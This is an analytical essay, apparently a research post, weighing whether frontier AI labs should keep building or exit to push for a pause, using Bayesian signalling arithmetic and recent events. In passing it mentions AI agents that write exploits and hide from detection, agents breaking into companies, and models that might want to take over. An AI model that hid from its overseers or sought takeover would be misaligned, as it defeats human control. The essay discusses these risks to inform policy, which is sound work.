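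Outsiders have stakes too. A nonprofit that warns about AI raises money from people who fear it, and a scientist who has predicted disaster for ten years would find it embarrassing to change their mind. A participant in the same discussion thought that having friends and colleagues who all believe something probably distorts judgment more than owning shares does. That applies to people who campaign against AI companies as well as to those who work at them.

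### How far a warning should move a listener

Bayes' rule shows how much a warning should count. If $D$ means that the next generation of models is seriously dangerous and $W$ means that someone gives a warning, then

$$\frac{P(D\mid W)}{P(\text{not }D\mid W)}=\frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not }D)}\times\frac{P(W\mid D)}{P(W\mid \text{not }D)}.$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the probability that the speaker would give this warning if the danger is real, divided by the probability that they would give it if the danger is not real. Suppose a senator initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is real, or odds of 1 to 4. The numbers below are invented.

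| Who gives the warning | Chance of the warning if the danger is real | Chance if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | The senator's belief afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company that may profit from sounding powerful | 80% | 60% | 1.3 | 25% |
| An independent scientist without access | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 38% |
| An independent evaluator with full access | 80% | 10% | 8 | 67% |
| A company that gives up most of its revenue to warn | 10% | 1% | 10 | 71% |

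The profitable company knows the most and rarely misses a real danger, but its warning hardly persuades the senator because it would probably have said the same thing even if there were no danger. The scientist misses half of the real dangers and is still more convincing. Few companies would give up most of their revenue even if the danger were real. When one does, the senator should take it very seriously, because hardly any company would do it without a real danger.

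This makes an exit a costly signal, an action that is more believable than words because someone who didn't mean it would be unlikely to accept the loss. The economist Michael Spence, who developed the theory in the 1970s to explain why employers value degrees, showed that the signal has to be harder to send for the people it is meant to exclude. A huge loss is therefore weak evidence if the company was going to lose the money anyway. If the senator suspects that the company was failing and wanted to leave with dignity, the 1% in the table might become 5%. The likelihood ratio would then fall to 2, and the senator's belief would rise only to 33%, less than after the scientist's warning.

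An evaluator is nearly as convincing as a company that quits, and no company has to close. This only works if evaluators can see what they need and publish what they find. OpenAI's terms for its first embedded assessors fall well short of that.

Given the numbers above, a company's decision to keep building is only weak evidence against its warnings. It would keep its revenue 90% of the time if the danger were real and 99% of the time if it weren't, so seeing it carry on should lower the senator's belief only from 20% to about 18%. Skeptics often say that AI companies would stop building if they believed their own warnings, but a company can sincerely believe its warning and keep building because it expects a rival to replace it. A listener who has never heard this reasoning may still reasonably find the behavior strange.

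### Whom people believe

Experiments outside AI support the idea that people are more persuasive when they argue against their own interest. In 1966, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read arguments about the powers of the courts, attributed to either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for weaker courts, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones.

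Who funds a study affects how even trained readers judge it. In a study published in 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, varying only the trials' quality and funding source. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high for company-funded trials as for trials funded by the National Institutes of Health. The doctors discounted rigorous company-funded trials as much as sloppy ones, so good evidence from a company had less influence than it deserved.

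Other people discount advice too little when the adviser has a conflict of interest. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had volunteers estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who could see it better, much as the public depends on AI companies for information. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was high. When they had to disclose this, their average suggestion rose from about $20 to about $24, apparently because they expected listeners to discount it or felt they had given fair warning. The volunteers didn't discount the advice enough, and their estimates were worse than without the disclosure. An AI company that admits its conflict of interest may therefore still mislead people.

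Polls find that most Americans don't trust AI companies. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 adults, found that 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same as in 2024. Even more, 67%, had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, up from 62%. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that the share of Americans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% within a year. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), AI companies had a net trust score of −14, which was better than the scores for large technology companies, news organizations and the federal government.

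*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a 2025 Gallup survey in which 72% of adults wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety, 48% wanted the government to do it, and 37% wanted the companies to. The preference for independence is large, though people were choosing who should run the tests, which isn't quite the same as saying whose warning they would believe.

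Despite these results, many people believe the companies' warnings. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a September Politico poll in which most Americans accepted AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. Later that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival.

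The public seems to believe AI companies' warnings about the danger but distrust their proposed remedies. In Verasight's June survey, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43% of adults thought the rules that AI companies propose are mainly designed to benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they are mainly designed to protect the public. Asked whether they trusted the US government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and the rest didn't know enough to choose. If most of the public is already worried, a lab gains little by quitting just to convince people that AI is dangerous. It might gain more if quitting made people trust its proposed remedies.

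Some evidence suggests that a sacrifice can earn this kind of trust. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), 1,087 adults answered open questions aloud in the spring. Most knew too little about the AI companies to tell them apart. But when the pollsters described how Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms and lost the Pentagon as a customer, people in both parties praised the company, and some took its blacklisting as proof that it was right. Several respondents also brought up, unprompted, the contradiction of warning about AI while building it, though they were talking about Elon Musk.

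### The model that Anthropic withheld

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, because it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. Instead, the company let selected organizations use it to find and fix flaws in their own software first.

Officials took the announcement seriously. Claudia Plattner, the president of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, responded by calling for a German AI safety institute. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model, which became the first to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network. The US government went further with later models. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes two months of restrictions on frontier models up to late July. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with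 export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities.

A contributor to the online forum LessWrong argued that Mythos Preview caused a stir less because of its hacking ability than because Anthropic gave up revenue and market share by withholding it. That sacrifice probably helped, but the evidence was also unusually easy to check. Software companies could confirm that a reported flaw was real, and the British institute could run its own tests. A government doesn't have to trust Anthropic's motives if its own experts get the same result. Most governments also have an agency responsible for dealing with hacking, while none has one for superintelligence.

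Mythos Preview is therefore good evidence that officials respond to a dangerous capability they can verify, but weaker evidence that they would respond to a company that gave up far more money over a danger they couldn't verify.

### Anthropic's call for a way to pause

Two months later, on June 4, Anthropic called for a way to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, in the same essay where it reported how much of its code Claude was writing. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* describes a much cooler reception. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, didn't think the call was genuine and believed Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology accused the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train".

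The timing made this suspicion reasonable. Anthropic had filed confidentially for its stock market listing only days before and had recently raised money at a valuation close to $1 trillion. Some researchers also suspected that its decision to withhold Mythos Preview, which had persuaded officials, was part of the same pattern of marketing.

Anthropic had inside knowledge and shared some of it, but it wasn't independent and gave up nothing by issuing the warning. Not everyone agreed about what its figures meant, and Giansiracusa thought they showed a helpful tool rather than "a great leap". METR's assessment of the company in October was more persuasive, at least to forecasters. The AI Futures Project shortened its timelines only slightly in August, two months after Anthropic published its figures, but a lot in November, mainly because of METR's findings. METR's evidence was also newer and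 more direct, so independence doesn't fully explain the difference. But METR had access and no shares to sell, a combination Anthropic lacked in June.

### A statement by 1,386 employees

On July 28, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. It had more than 1,100 signatures at the start and later reached 1,386. The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence.

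The statement committed nobody to slowing down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that the signers he had talked to wanted the option to pause later, rather than a pause now. Signers therefore risked little, particularly employees whose chief executive had signed too. Still, the statement is harder to dismiss as one company's marketing because bitter rivals agreed on it. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, considered this agreement a warning in itself.

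The 1,386 signatures are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the signers aren't independent. They work at a handful of companies, read the same results and talk to each other, so most of what the thousandth signer knows is already reflected in the first hundred signatures. If the signatures were independent, a likelihood ratio of only 1.05 for each would multiply to more than $10^{29}$, enough to settle almost any question. The signers also share a financial interest in the industry's importance, and agreement between rivals can't remove that.

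The signatures may have mattered more to the signers themselves. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps create common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. An OpenAI employee who privately favors a slowdown may keep quiet if she thinks her colleagues would disapprove. Once OpenAI's chief scientist has signed, she can raise the subject at work with much less risk, even if no one in Washington reads the statement.

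### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on September 8. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Sanders already wanted tighter rules for AI, so his promise is weak evidence that the resignation changed anyone's mind in Congress.

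Coxon expected people to suspect a marketing stunt, and he had a good answer. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares vested and no longer stood to gain from raising the company's value. Earlier researchers who resigned over safety had mostly stayed for years and presumably kept their shares. But Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months and still owned shares in OpenAI.

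The size of the sacrifice doesn't explain the attention he got. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now works at the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. He expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth, although OpenAI later let him keep them. Kokotajlo's warning reached far fewer people at first. Resigning in public wasn't unusual either. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reports that at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within a week in February, including a safety researcher at Anthropic who warned that "the world is in peril". By September, people had more reason to listen because they had spent the summer reading about AI agents breaking into real companies.

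Coxon's inside knowledge was also less specific than the reaction suggests. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He worried that pressure to race would make the company cut corners later, and he thought people at the labs were sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI and China. He was a good witness to what his colleagues believe, but he didn't reveal a hidden danger. His resignation should persuade people that researchers are sincere when they say AI might kill everyone, but it is weaker evidence that they are right.

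The most informative statement came from someone who stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as adding that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Hubinger has inside knowledge because he is responsible for much of this work, and his admission seemed to go against the interest of his employer, which was about to sell shares to the public.

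Trent (2026) wasn't persuaded by any of this. His blog post *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* places Coxon's resignation, Hubinger's reply and Amodei's essay of September 12 in one sequence and calls that sequence "the product". He thinks fear helps Anthropic attract investors, talent and favorable laws, but he accepts that agents that can write exploits and hide are a real security problem. He objects to who would write the rules, and an employee's resignation doesn't address that objection.

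### What insiders can say

Hubinger kept his job, but an insider's freedom to speak depends on the employer. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had broken its protocols for sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). On October 9, the company called this a "breach of trust" and denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out.

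The researchers give a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, summarized in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor, and according to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Korbak wrote separately that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

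Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI hasn't published what the researchers shared. A company does need to protect some information, even from well-meaning people, since details about training can help a rival or a hostile government. But in an earlier case, in 2024, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, mainly, it said, for sharing a document with outsiders. Aschenbrenner said the company had told him that it fired him instead of warning him because of a memo he had written about its security.

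The dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking up even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate. The three researchers fear that the company's statements about them have already made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. An employee who can't tell exactly which conversation with METR led to Korbak's dismissal may avoid all the difficult ones. SB 53 protects whistleblowers who report to state or federal authorities or to responsible people inside the company, but not those who report to outside evaluators.

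This affects how the public should interpret silence from employees. If they could speak freely, a year without alarming reports from inside a lab would be somewhat reassuring. If speaking might end their careers, they would often keep quiet even when something was wrong, so their silence would be much less reassuring. An employee who resigns escapes part of this problem, but usually still has a duty of confidentiality and immediately loses access to new information.

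### Closing a company as a warning

The writer Michael Dickens wants a whole frontier company to do what Coxon did. The company would shut down and announce that powerful AI could end the human race, that it doesn't know how to make the technology safe, and that it refuses to be responsible for the result. Dickens thinks policymakers would find this very hard to ignore. It would also show the other companies that coordination might be possible, since several of them have said they would like to slow down if their rivals did.

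Dickens argues that a shutdown would be better than racing with some safety research on the side, though he doesn't expect it to produce good regulation by itself. An obvious objection is that the world would lose the most careful company's research. Dickens replies that this research isn't doing much to reduce the risk, and that the company could spend its whole budget on safety research and international coordination until the money ran out. Anthropic has enough cash to pay for an enormous amount of such work, but it has committed to spend far more than that on computing power. Unless it could cancel those commitments, its suppliers would claim much of the cash.

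A commenter replying to Dickens thought that only OpenAI or Anthropic could make the warning work. If a weaker company closed, most people would assume that it was losing money and had found an elaborate excuse. The senator in the Bayesian example has the same suspicion. A company that wants people to believe its reason for leaving has to leave while it is still doing well, which is when its employees and investors have the most to lose.

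Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has discussed the same decision in a personal capacity. He said that if he ran an AI company whose model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would stop. The harder case is a model that might be able to take over and might want to. In that case, he said, the big question is what a pause would accomplish. The world might see that Anthropic was serious and regulate AI, or other companies might stop too. Or people might dismiss the company as "crazy safety doomers" and continue the race. Karnofsky said he would ask his policy team which outcome was more likely, and that he couldn't name a test score that would settle whether to pause.

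A rough calculation shows how much depends on his question. In the earlier example with a two-year wait, building lowered the risk by one percentage point. Suppose an exit would lower it by 20 points if governments responded and not at all otherwise. Exiting would then be better than building if the chance of a response were above 5%. If a response would lower the risk by only 5 points, the chance would have to be above 20%. Reasonable people could put the chance above or below either figure, because no leading AI company has ever quit.

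A piece of fiction on LessWrong, written as a news report in the spring of 2026, imagines the response to Anthropic halting all new training runs. The company loses an estimated $150 billion to $250 billion in value, and five countries soon issue a joint statement in support. The author wanted to challenge the assumption that a unilateral pause would accomplish nothing, but later conceded that governments would probably react more slowly than in the story.

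The best criticism was that Anthropic, in the story, gives too little evidence. It says only that its safety techniques "are not yet adequate" for its latest models, and journalists have to guess what it saw. One reader replied that a company that wants the world to do something unusual has to produce conclusive evidence. OpenAI's board learned this in 2023, when it dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid", gave the public no examples, and had to reinstate him within days. Giving up money can show that a company is sincere, but a sincere company can still be wrong, and other governments and labs would want to see the evidence before making sacrifices of their own.

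Another reader sketched a pause that might work. Anthropic would first try every fix it could think of and record the failures. METR and Britain's AI Security Institute would check the results, and Anthropic would present them to the other labs, some of which might have seen similar problems in their own models. Amodei, with a government expert beside him, would then ask Congress for a specific law. This plan relies less on the pause itself to persuade people, and Anthropic could do much of the preparation while still building. It would have to be careful about what it published, since a full description of a frightening new capability could help someone else build it, but evaluators could examine the details in private.

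A company can also make this move only once. One participant in a related discussion called a unilateral pause irreversible and thought it very unlikely to spread. If the world dismissed the pause, the company would have lost both its credibility and its lead, and its engineers' knowledge of the frontier would be out of date within months. A company can repeat smaller steps, but they are less convincing. When Anthropic delayed a training run by six weeks in November, its shares rose, so people had little reason to treat the delay as proof that the company was alarmed.

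## Which strategy each combination of beliefs favors

A company can leave the frontier only once, so it has to weigh leaving against everything it could do by staying. The formula for comparing building with abstaining puts these effects on one scale. Building lowers the risk of catastrophe if

$$q\,(r_{\text{rival}} - r_{\text{own}}) + N + P - A - C > 0.$$

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a safety-focused lab has a 25% chance of building the system that decides the outcome. A rival's system would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, and the lab's own would carry 15%. The lab removes 1 percentage point of risk through norms and half a point through better regulation. It adds 1 point through acceleration, and it gives up work from outside that would have removed another point. All of these numbers are invented. They give

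$$0.25 \times 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.005 - 0.01 - 0.01 = 0.0075,$$

so building lowers the risk by 0.75 points, from 19% to 18.25%.

Fairly small changes in these beliefs reverse this result. If the lab is no safer than its rivals, building raises the risk by 0.5 points. If the lab is as safe as it hoped but accelerates the field twice as much, building raises the risk by 0.25 points. The table shows how much each belief can change, with the others fixed, before building stops reducing the risk.

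| Belief | Value in the example | Building stops helping when it is |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gap | 5 points | Below 2 points |
| Chance that the lab's system decides the outcome ($q$) | 25% | Below 10% |
| Norms ($N$) | 1 point | Below 0.25 points |
| Regulation ($P$) | 0.5 points | Below −0.25 points |
| Acceleration ($A$) | 1 point | Above 1.75 points |
| Work from outside ($C$) | 1 point | Above 1.75 points |

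Someone who favors building would still favor it if they decided that a lab building frontier AI gives legislators no useful help. Beliefs about regulation would change their mind only if they thought the lab made the rules worse, as critics who worry about regulatory capture do.

The overall level of danger doesn't by itself change the answer. The answer would be the same if the two systems carried risks of 50% and 45% instead of 20% and 15%. But if the lab's care removed a fixed share of the risk, doubling the original risks to 40% and 30% would change the answer, and building would lower the total risk by 2 percentage points.

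The safety gap is probably the belief most worth debating, because a gap of 2 points is harder to achieve than it looks. Two forecasters guessed how much a careful lab could change its own risk by doubling its safety effort. One guessed about 3% of the risk and the other 0.4%. If the risk is 20%, the first guess amounts to 0.6 points and the second to less than 0.1. A lab could differ from its rivals in more than effort, but a builder who claims a gap of 5 points needs to explain what produces it.

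An organization that wants a halt also needs a large effect. In this example, its outside work would have to reduce the risk by more than 1.75 percentage points to beat building. If a halt would cut the risk from 20% to 10%, the organization would have to raise the chance of a halt by more than 17.5 percentage points. If a halt would cut the risk to 2%, an increase of about 10 points would be enough. Very few organizations could achieve either increase alone, though a leading company might by stopping work on frontier AI.

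### Where adding the terms misleads

The table changes one belief at a time, but a lab usually can't change one effect of its work without changing others. Suppose the lab takes a clear lead, and $q$ rises to 40% and the benefit through norms to 1.5 points. With everything else fixed, building would lower the risk by 2 points. But a larger lead also speeds up the field. If the added risk from acceleration rises to 2.5 points, building lowers the risk by only 0.5 points, less than it did before the lab took the lead.

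Norms and the safety gap also overlap. If rivals copy a precaution that makes their systems 1 point safer, the total risk falls by only 0.75 points, because the lab's own system determines the outcome a quarter of the time. Counting the full point would overstate the benefit of building by a third of the original result.

It also matters why a gap closes. If the lab lowers its standards until its system is as dangerous as everyone else's, building becomes harmful. If every rival instead copies the lab until all of their systems carry a 15% risk, the world is 5 percentage points safer. A critic who shows that companies have become more alike therefore still has to show whether the lab got worse or its rivals improved.

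Beliefs also tend to come in groups. Someone who thinks alignment will take decades will probably expect careful labs to be only slightly safer, a lost month to do more harm, and a halt to be worth more. Two hypothetical people might agree about regulation (0.5 points) and $q$ (25%) but about little else.

| | Builder | Abstainer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gap | 10 points | 2 points |
| Norms | 2 points | 1 point |
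| Acceleration | 0.5 points | 2 points |
| Work from outside | 0.5 points | 3 points |
| **Effect of building** | **Lowers risk by 4 points** | **Raises risk by 3 points** |

The builder and the abstainer could each accept the other's figure on any one row without changing their decision. So no single one of these four beliefs is a crux for either person, though together the four determine what each decides. This may be one reason debates about building change so few minds. Either side can lose an argument about acceleration, for example, and correctly conclude that it should keep its decision.

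### Five strategies and the beliefs behind them

| Strategy | Beliefs that favor it |
|---|---|
| Lead the frontier | Rivals would get there at about the same time anyway. The lab is much safer and will stay so. Rivals copy a leader far more than a follower. A year or two of extra safety work is enough. |
| Follow closely | Leading speeds up the field a lot. Rivals copy a strong follower nearly as much. Takeoff is slow enough that a lab a few months behind still matters. |
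| Build now and leave at a set trigger | Present models teach more than they endanger. Danger will give a measurable warning. The company will be able and willing to stop. |
| Leave and campaign for a halt | Safety will take many years. The lab is only slightly safer than its rivals. Its departure would change minds. The world could restart development later. |
| Work from outside, as an evaluator or in government | The organization is far from the frontier, or would add more pressure than safety. Outsiders can get the access they need. Good evaluators and officials are scarcer than good developers. |

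**Leading** depends most on a large and lasting safety gap, because being in front increases the effect of a gap but doesn't help a lab without one. Amodei's position is closest to this row, although he now wants the whole field to slow down. In his September essay, he described Anthropic's approach as "a middle way" between not building and building too fast. His concern that authoritarian states might build AI first is a better argument against the United States stopping than against Anthropic stopping, because Anthropic's nearest replacements are American companies.

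**Following closely** suits someone who accepts most of the case for building but worries about the pace of AI progress. A fast takeoff would ruin this strategy, because a lag of a few months would then cover far more progress, and studying the follower's models might reveal little about the leader's. A follower also has to persuade customers to pay for the second-best model, and frontier models have become so expensive to build that this could be the harder problem.

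**Leaving at a trigger** appeals to people who think the right choice will change as models improve. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) separates three things that safe development requires: progress on safety itself, the ability to judge how risky a new capability is, and the ability to hold back when necessary. Labs that argue for building usually stress safety progress. A lab with a trigger must also be able to judge risk well enough to know when it has reached the trigger, and to hold back once it has. Westover compares a policy of blocking only dangerous models to driving toward a cliff and planning to stop near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected. A lab with a trigger faces the same danger, so it should set the trigger well before the point where it would regret having continued.

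**Leaving to campaign for a halt** makes sense for someone who thinks the careful labs can't make superintelligence safe in the time available. The case for it also depends on whether a halt would be temporary. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, KatjaGrace (2026) thinks the world is unlikely to stop AI and then fail to restart it for an extremely long time, because people are unlikely to forget something so valuable. KatjaGrace compares the worry to that of a person on fire who refuses help for fear of never being warm again.

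wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, takes the opposite view. Recent progress depends on a huge rise in investment, and investors frighten easily. Once a pause broke the momentum, the money might not return, and AI would improve only as fast as ordinary gains in chips allowed. wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Leicht makes a milder objection, that halting and then resuming from a worse position would be a blunder.

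The formula can't settle this because it leaves out the benefits of AI, but similar arithmetic helps. Suppose a halt would lower the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, and someone considers a permanent halt half as bad as a catastrophe. The halt would then be worthwhile if its chance of becoming permanent were below 20%. The chance seems lower than that, since the chips, the published research and the demand would all still exist. But long halts do happen. US regulators approved no new nuclear reactors for construction between 1978 and 2012.

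**Working from outside** is the best choice for most organizations that haven't started building. If they started now, they would need years to reach the frontier and would add competitive pressure on the way. Working from outside also depends least on the disputed beliefs. An evaluator does little to speed up AI development and doesn't need to win a race, and its findings help whether development slows down or continues. The weakness of this strategy is that if a company can shut an evaluator out at any time, the evaluator may learn nothing when its findings matter most.

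### Clymer's plan for a responsible developer

A company can switch rows over time. Joshua Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025) describes when an imaginary company called Magma should do so. Magma cares only about preventing a world takeover, whether by AI or by people using it. In early 2025 it is within a few months of the frontier, expects AI to be able to automate AI research within three years, and doesn't know how hard safety will be.

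Clymer recommends that Magma build at nearly full speed until AI speeds up the software side of AI research about threefold. Before then, safety work shouldn't slow Magma by more than about 5%. Clymer admits that this sounds reckless, but argues that restraint would achieve little because early models can't do extreme harm, and governments and rivals have little interest in slowing down. Better models would also bring revenue, influence and more convincing demonstrations of danger.

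Magma would spend most of its safety budget on warning the public, strengthening its security against theft by governments, and preparing to use AI for safety research. If AI made that research ten times as fast for eight months, Magma would get more than six years of progress. A lab that left the frontier early would miss this period. But AI would speed up capability research too, so the extra safety research helps only if Magma can direct enough of its AI toward safety.

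After the threefold speedup, Clymer sees three ways forward:

1. If a long pause agreed with other developers is plausible, Magma should always choose it.
2. If it isn't, and Magma is unlikely to fall decisively behind, it should aim to automate its research, including its safety research, with AI systems at least as trustworthy as its human staff.
3. If there is no prospect of a pause and Magma is likely to fall decisively behind, it should stop competing and put far more of its resources into safety.

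Clymer holds the last two rules only weakly and calls the threefold figure fairly arbitrary, but it is still useful because the leading companies may have passed it. Clymer guessed that a threefold speedup in software research would make overall AI progress about 1.5 times as fast. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that overall progress was about 1.7 times as fast. That estimate is uncertain and its baseline differs somewhat from Clymer's, but a company following this plan should probably be choosing by now.

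Under the first rule, the organization would ask whether a coordinated pause is plausible. Leaders of several companies have called for a slowdown, and Amodei welcomed a new hotline through which the United States and China can report AI incidents. But the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had called for coordinated pacing without starting a formal pause. It also warned that important groups may not engage until the American or Chinese government treats pacing as at least a possibility. Still, the rule only requires a pause to be plausible, and someone could reasonably argue that the industry has already met that condition.

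If it hasn't, the second rule applies to Anthropic, which is among the leaders. Under that rule, Anthropic would work toward AI that does the company's research without people. Amodei wants a law against AI building its successors without human involvement, and calls it dangerous for any company to try. Clymer's condition about trustworthiness is meant to address this danger, but no one yet has a reliable way to check it. A company that follows the plan and can't meet the condition has no obvious next step, because the plan advises only companies that are falling behind to leave.

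One problem with Clymer's third rule is that it has companies leave when their departure would attract the least attention. One reader of the plan guessed there was perhaps a 15% chance that the main players would listen if OpenAI was in the lead and shut down because its AI had done something extremely dangerous. The same reader thought everyone would ignore a company that quit while it was behind.

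Clymer gives two reasons for the rule besides attention. First, a company six months behind might have only a few months to influence the leader before AI takes over the leader's research, so it should use its chips and staff for safety while that can still help. Second, stopping would make the company's warnings more believable, because officials might otherwise suspect that it wanted to slow the leader down so it could catch up. Another reader suggested spending all the remaining assets on research and lobbying, which would be useful even if no one treated the exit as a signal.

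### Whether a company would keep a promise to leave

Clymer argues that a company among the leaders can keep building because it can always leave later. This treats leaving like a financial option, which is valuable because its holder can wait for more information at no extra cost. But an AI company has more to lose by leaving each year, and it is most tempted to stay when its models are most powerful.

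Anthropic's record isn't encouraging on this point. The company replaced its original rule for pausing once the rule became hard to follow. Amodei repeated the promise to stop in November, but didn't name any evidence that would trigger it. Clymer's plan is no firmer and isn't meant to be. Clymer describes it as a rough playbook that outsiders couldn't enforce.

How likely a company must be to keep its promise to leave depends on how much harm it would do by staying. Suppose, using invented numbers, that building until the trigger lowers the risk by 0.75 points compared with leaving today, but staying past the trigger adds 2 points. A company that breaks its promise then raises the risk by 1.25 points overall, so building now and leaving later beats leaving today only if the chance of keeping the promise is above 62.5%.

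A company could raise that chance by giving up some control. It could publish a trigger that outsiders can measure and let an embedded evaluator decide when it has been met. It could sign computing contracts that are shorter or that it can cancel if the trigger is met. It could also set money aside for staff who would lose their shares. Each step would require a sacrifice now, so taking it would be better evidence than another assurance. Investors would probably resist the contracts most, because the cheapest computing power usually comes with the longest commitments.

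### Pause, negotiate, and resume only if talks fail

The AI Futures Project would begin with a pause. In Lifland's sequence, the United States pauses AI research and development and tries very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It resumes slowly, and only if the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race, and it then also tries to slow China down.

The AI Futures Project has two kinds of agreement in mind. One is MIRI's halt, and the other is the project's own proposal in *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), which is presented as a recommendation, not a prediction. In that scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. Countries can then see what everyone is doing and enforce limits.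 This would change the argument about replaceability, because builders now treat other capable companies as a reason to keep racing, but under the deal those companies would advance slowly together.

In practice, rules could start in the United States. Lifland and colleagues argue that a domestic slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and the methods they could steal would be less advanced. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capability research at 15% of a company's computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They don't think a year would be enough to prevent a takeover, so they would use it to set up a more durable agreement.

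This sequence is mainly a plan for governments and doesn't require a lab to quit. If the talks failed, the United States would need companies that could still build at the frontier, and the plan would go better if one of them were careful. A lab that supports the plan could therefore keep building, lobby for the pause, and stop when the law took effect. The main reason to quit before then would be to make the pause more likely.

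In response to the view that a careful company is the lesser evil, the AI Futures Project agrees that choosing the lesser evil is generally right, but won't advocate a strategy with such a high chance of extinction or dictatorship. It expects the winner of the race to have only a small lead and not to slow down alone. Even if the winner's AI followed instructions, a tiny group of people might control the world's only superintelligences for some months. That would shrink the safety gap between careful and less careful companies, since careful people might also misuse such power. Still, this is mostly an argument about what to advocate. A company can ask for a pause while it builds, and the two conflict only if building makes the request less effective.

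### Whether a company may impose the risk at all

All these comparisons assume that a lab should build if building lowers total risk. Some people reject that assumption because they think no private organization may expose everyone on Earth to a serious chance of death, whatever its competitors do. For them, the formula is useful only for choosing among ways to abstain.

This objection is about the people who bear the risk, who haven't agreed to it and can't avoid it, whereas Williams's objection to the excuse of replaceability was about the integrity of the person acting. In an online debate about Anthropic, one participant compared building frontier AI to murder, arguing that if several people are planning to kill Bob, you still may not try to kill him yourself by a method that is slightly less likely to work.

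An opponent replied that refusing to murder someone normally leaves that person alive, while a lab that refuses to build may leave everyone in greater danger. A closer comparison is a surgeon who operates on an unconscious patient, imposing a risk without consent. Most people approve because the patient would probably die otherwise. But other doctors have checked the surgeon's training, and the surgeon has no large financial stake in the operation. An AI company both profits from building and judges whether building makes everyone safer.

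Because of that conflict of interest, even people who care only about consequences have a reason to want a firm rule. The participant who brought up Bob argued that people predict consequences badly, so they do better with lines they won't cross. A rule against racing toward extinction is worthless if every company can exempt itself whenever its own calculation favors racing. The opponent answered that the rule against murder works because nearly everyone accepts it. One lab that obeyed a rule its rivals ignored would protect few people. The argument for a rule is a more convincing reason for governments to bind every company than for a single lab to stop.

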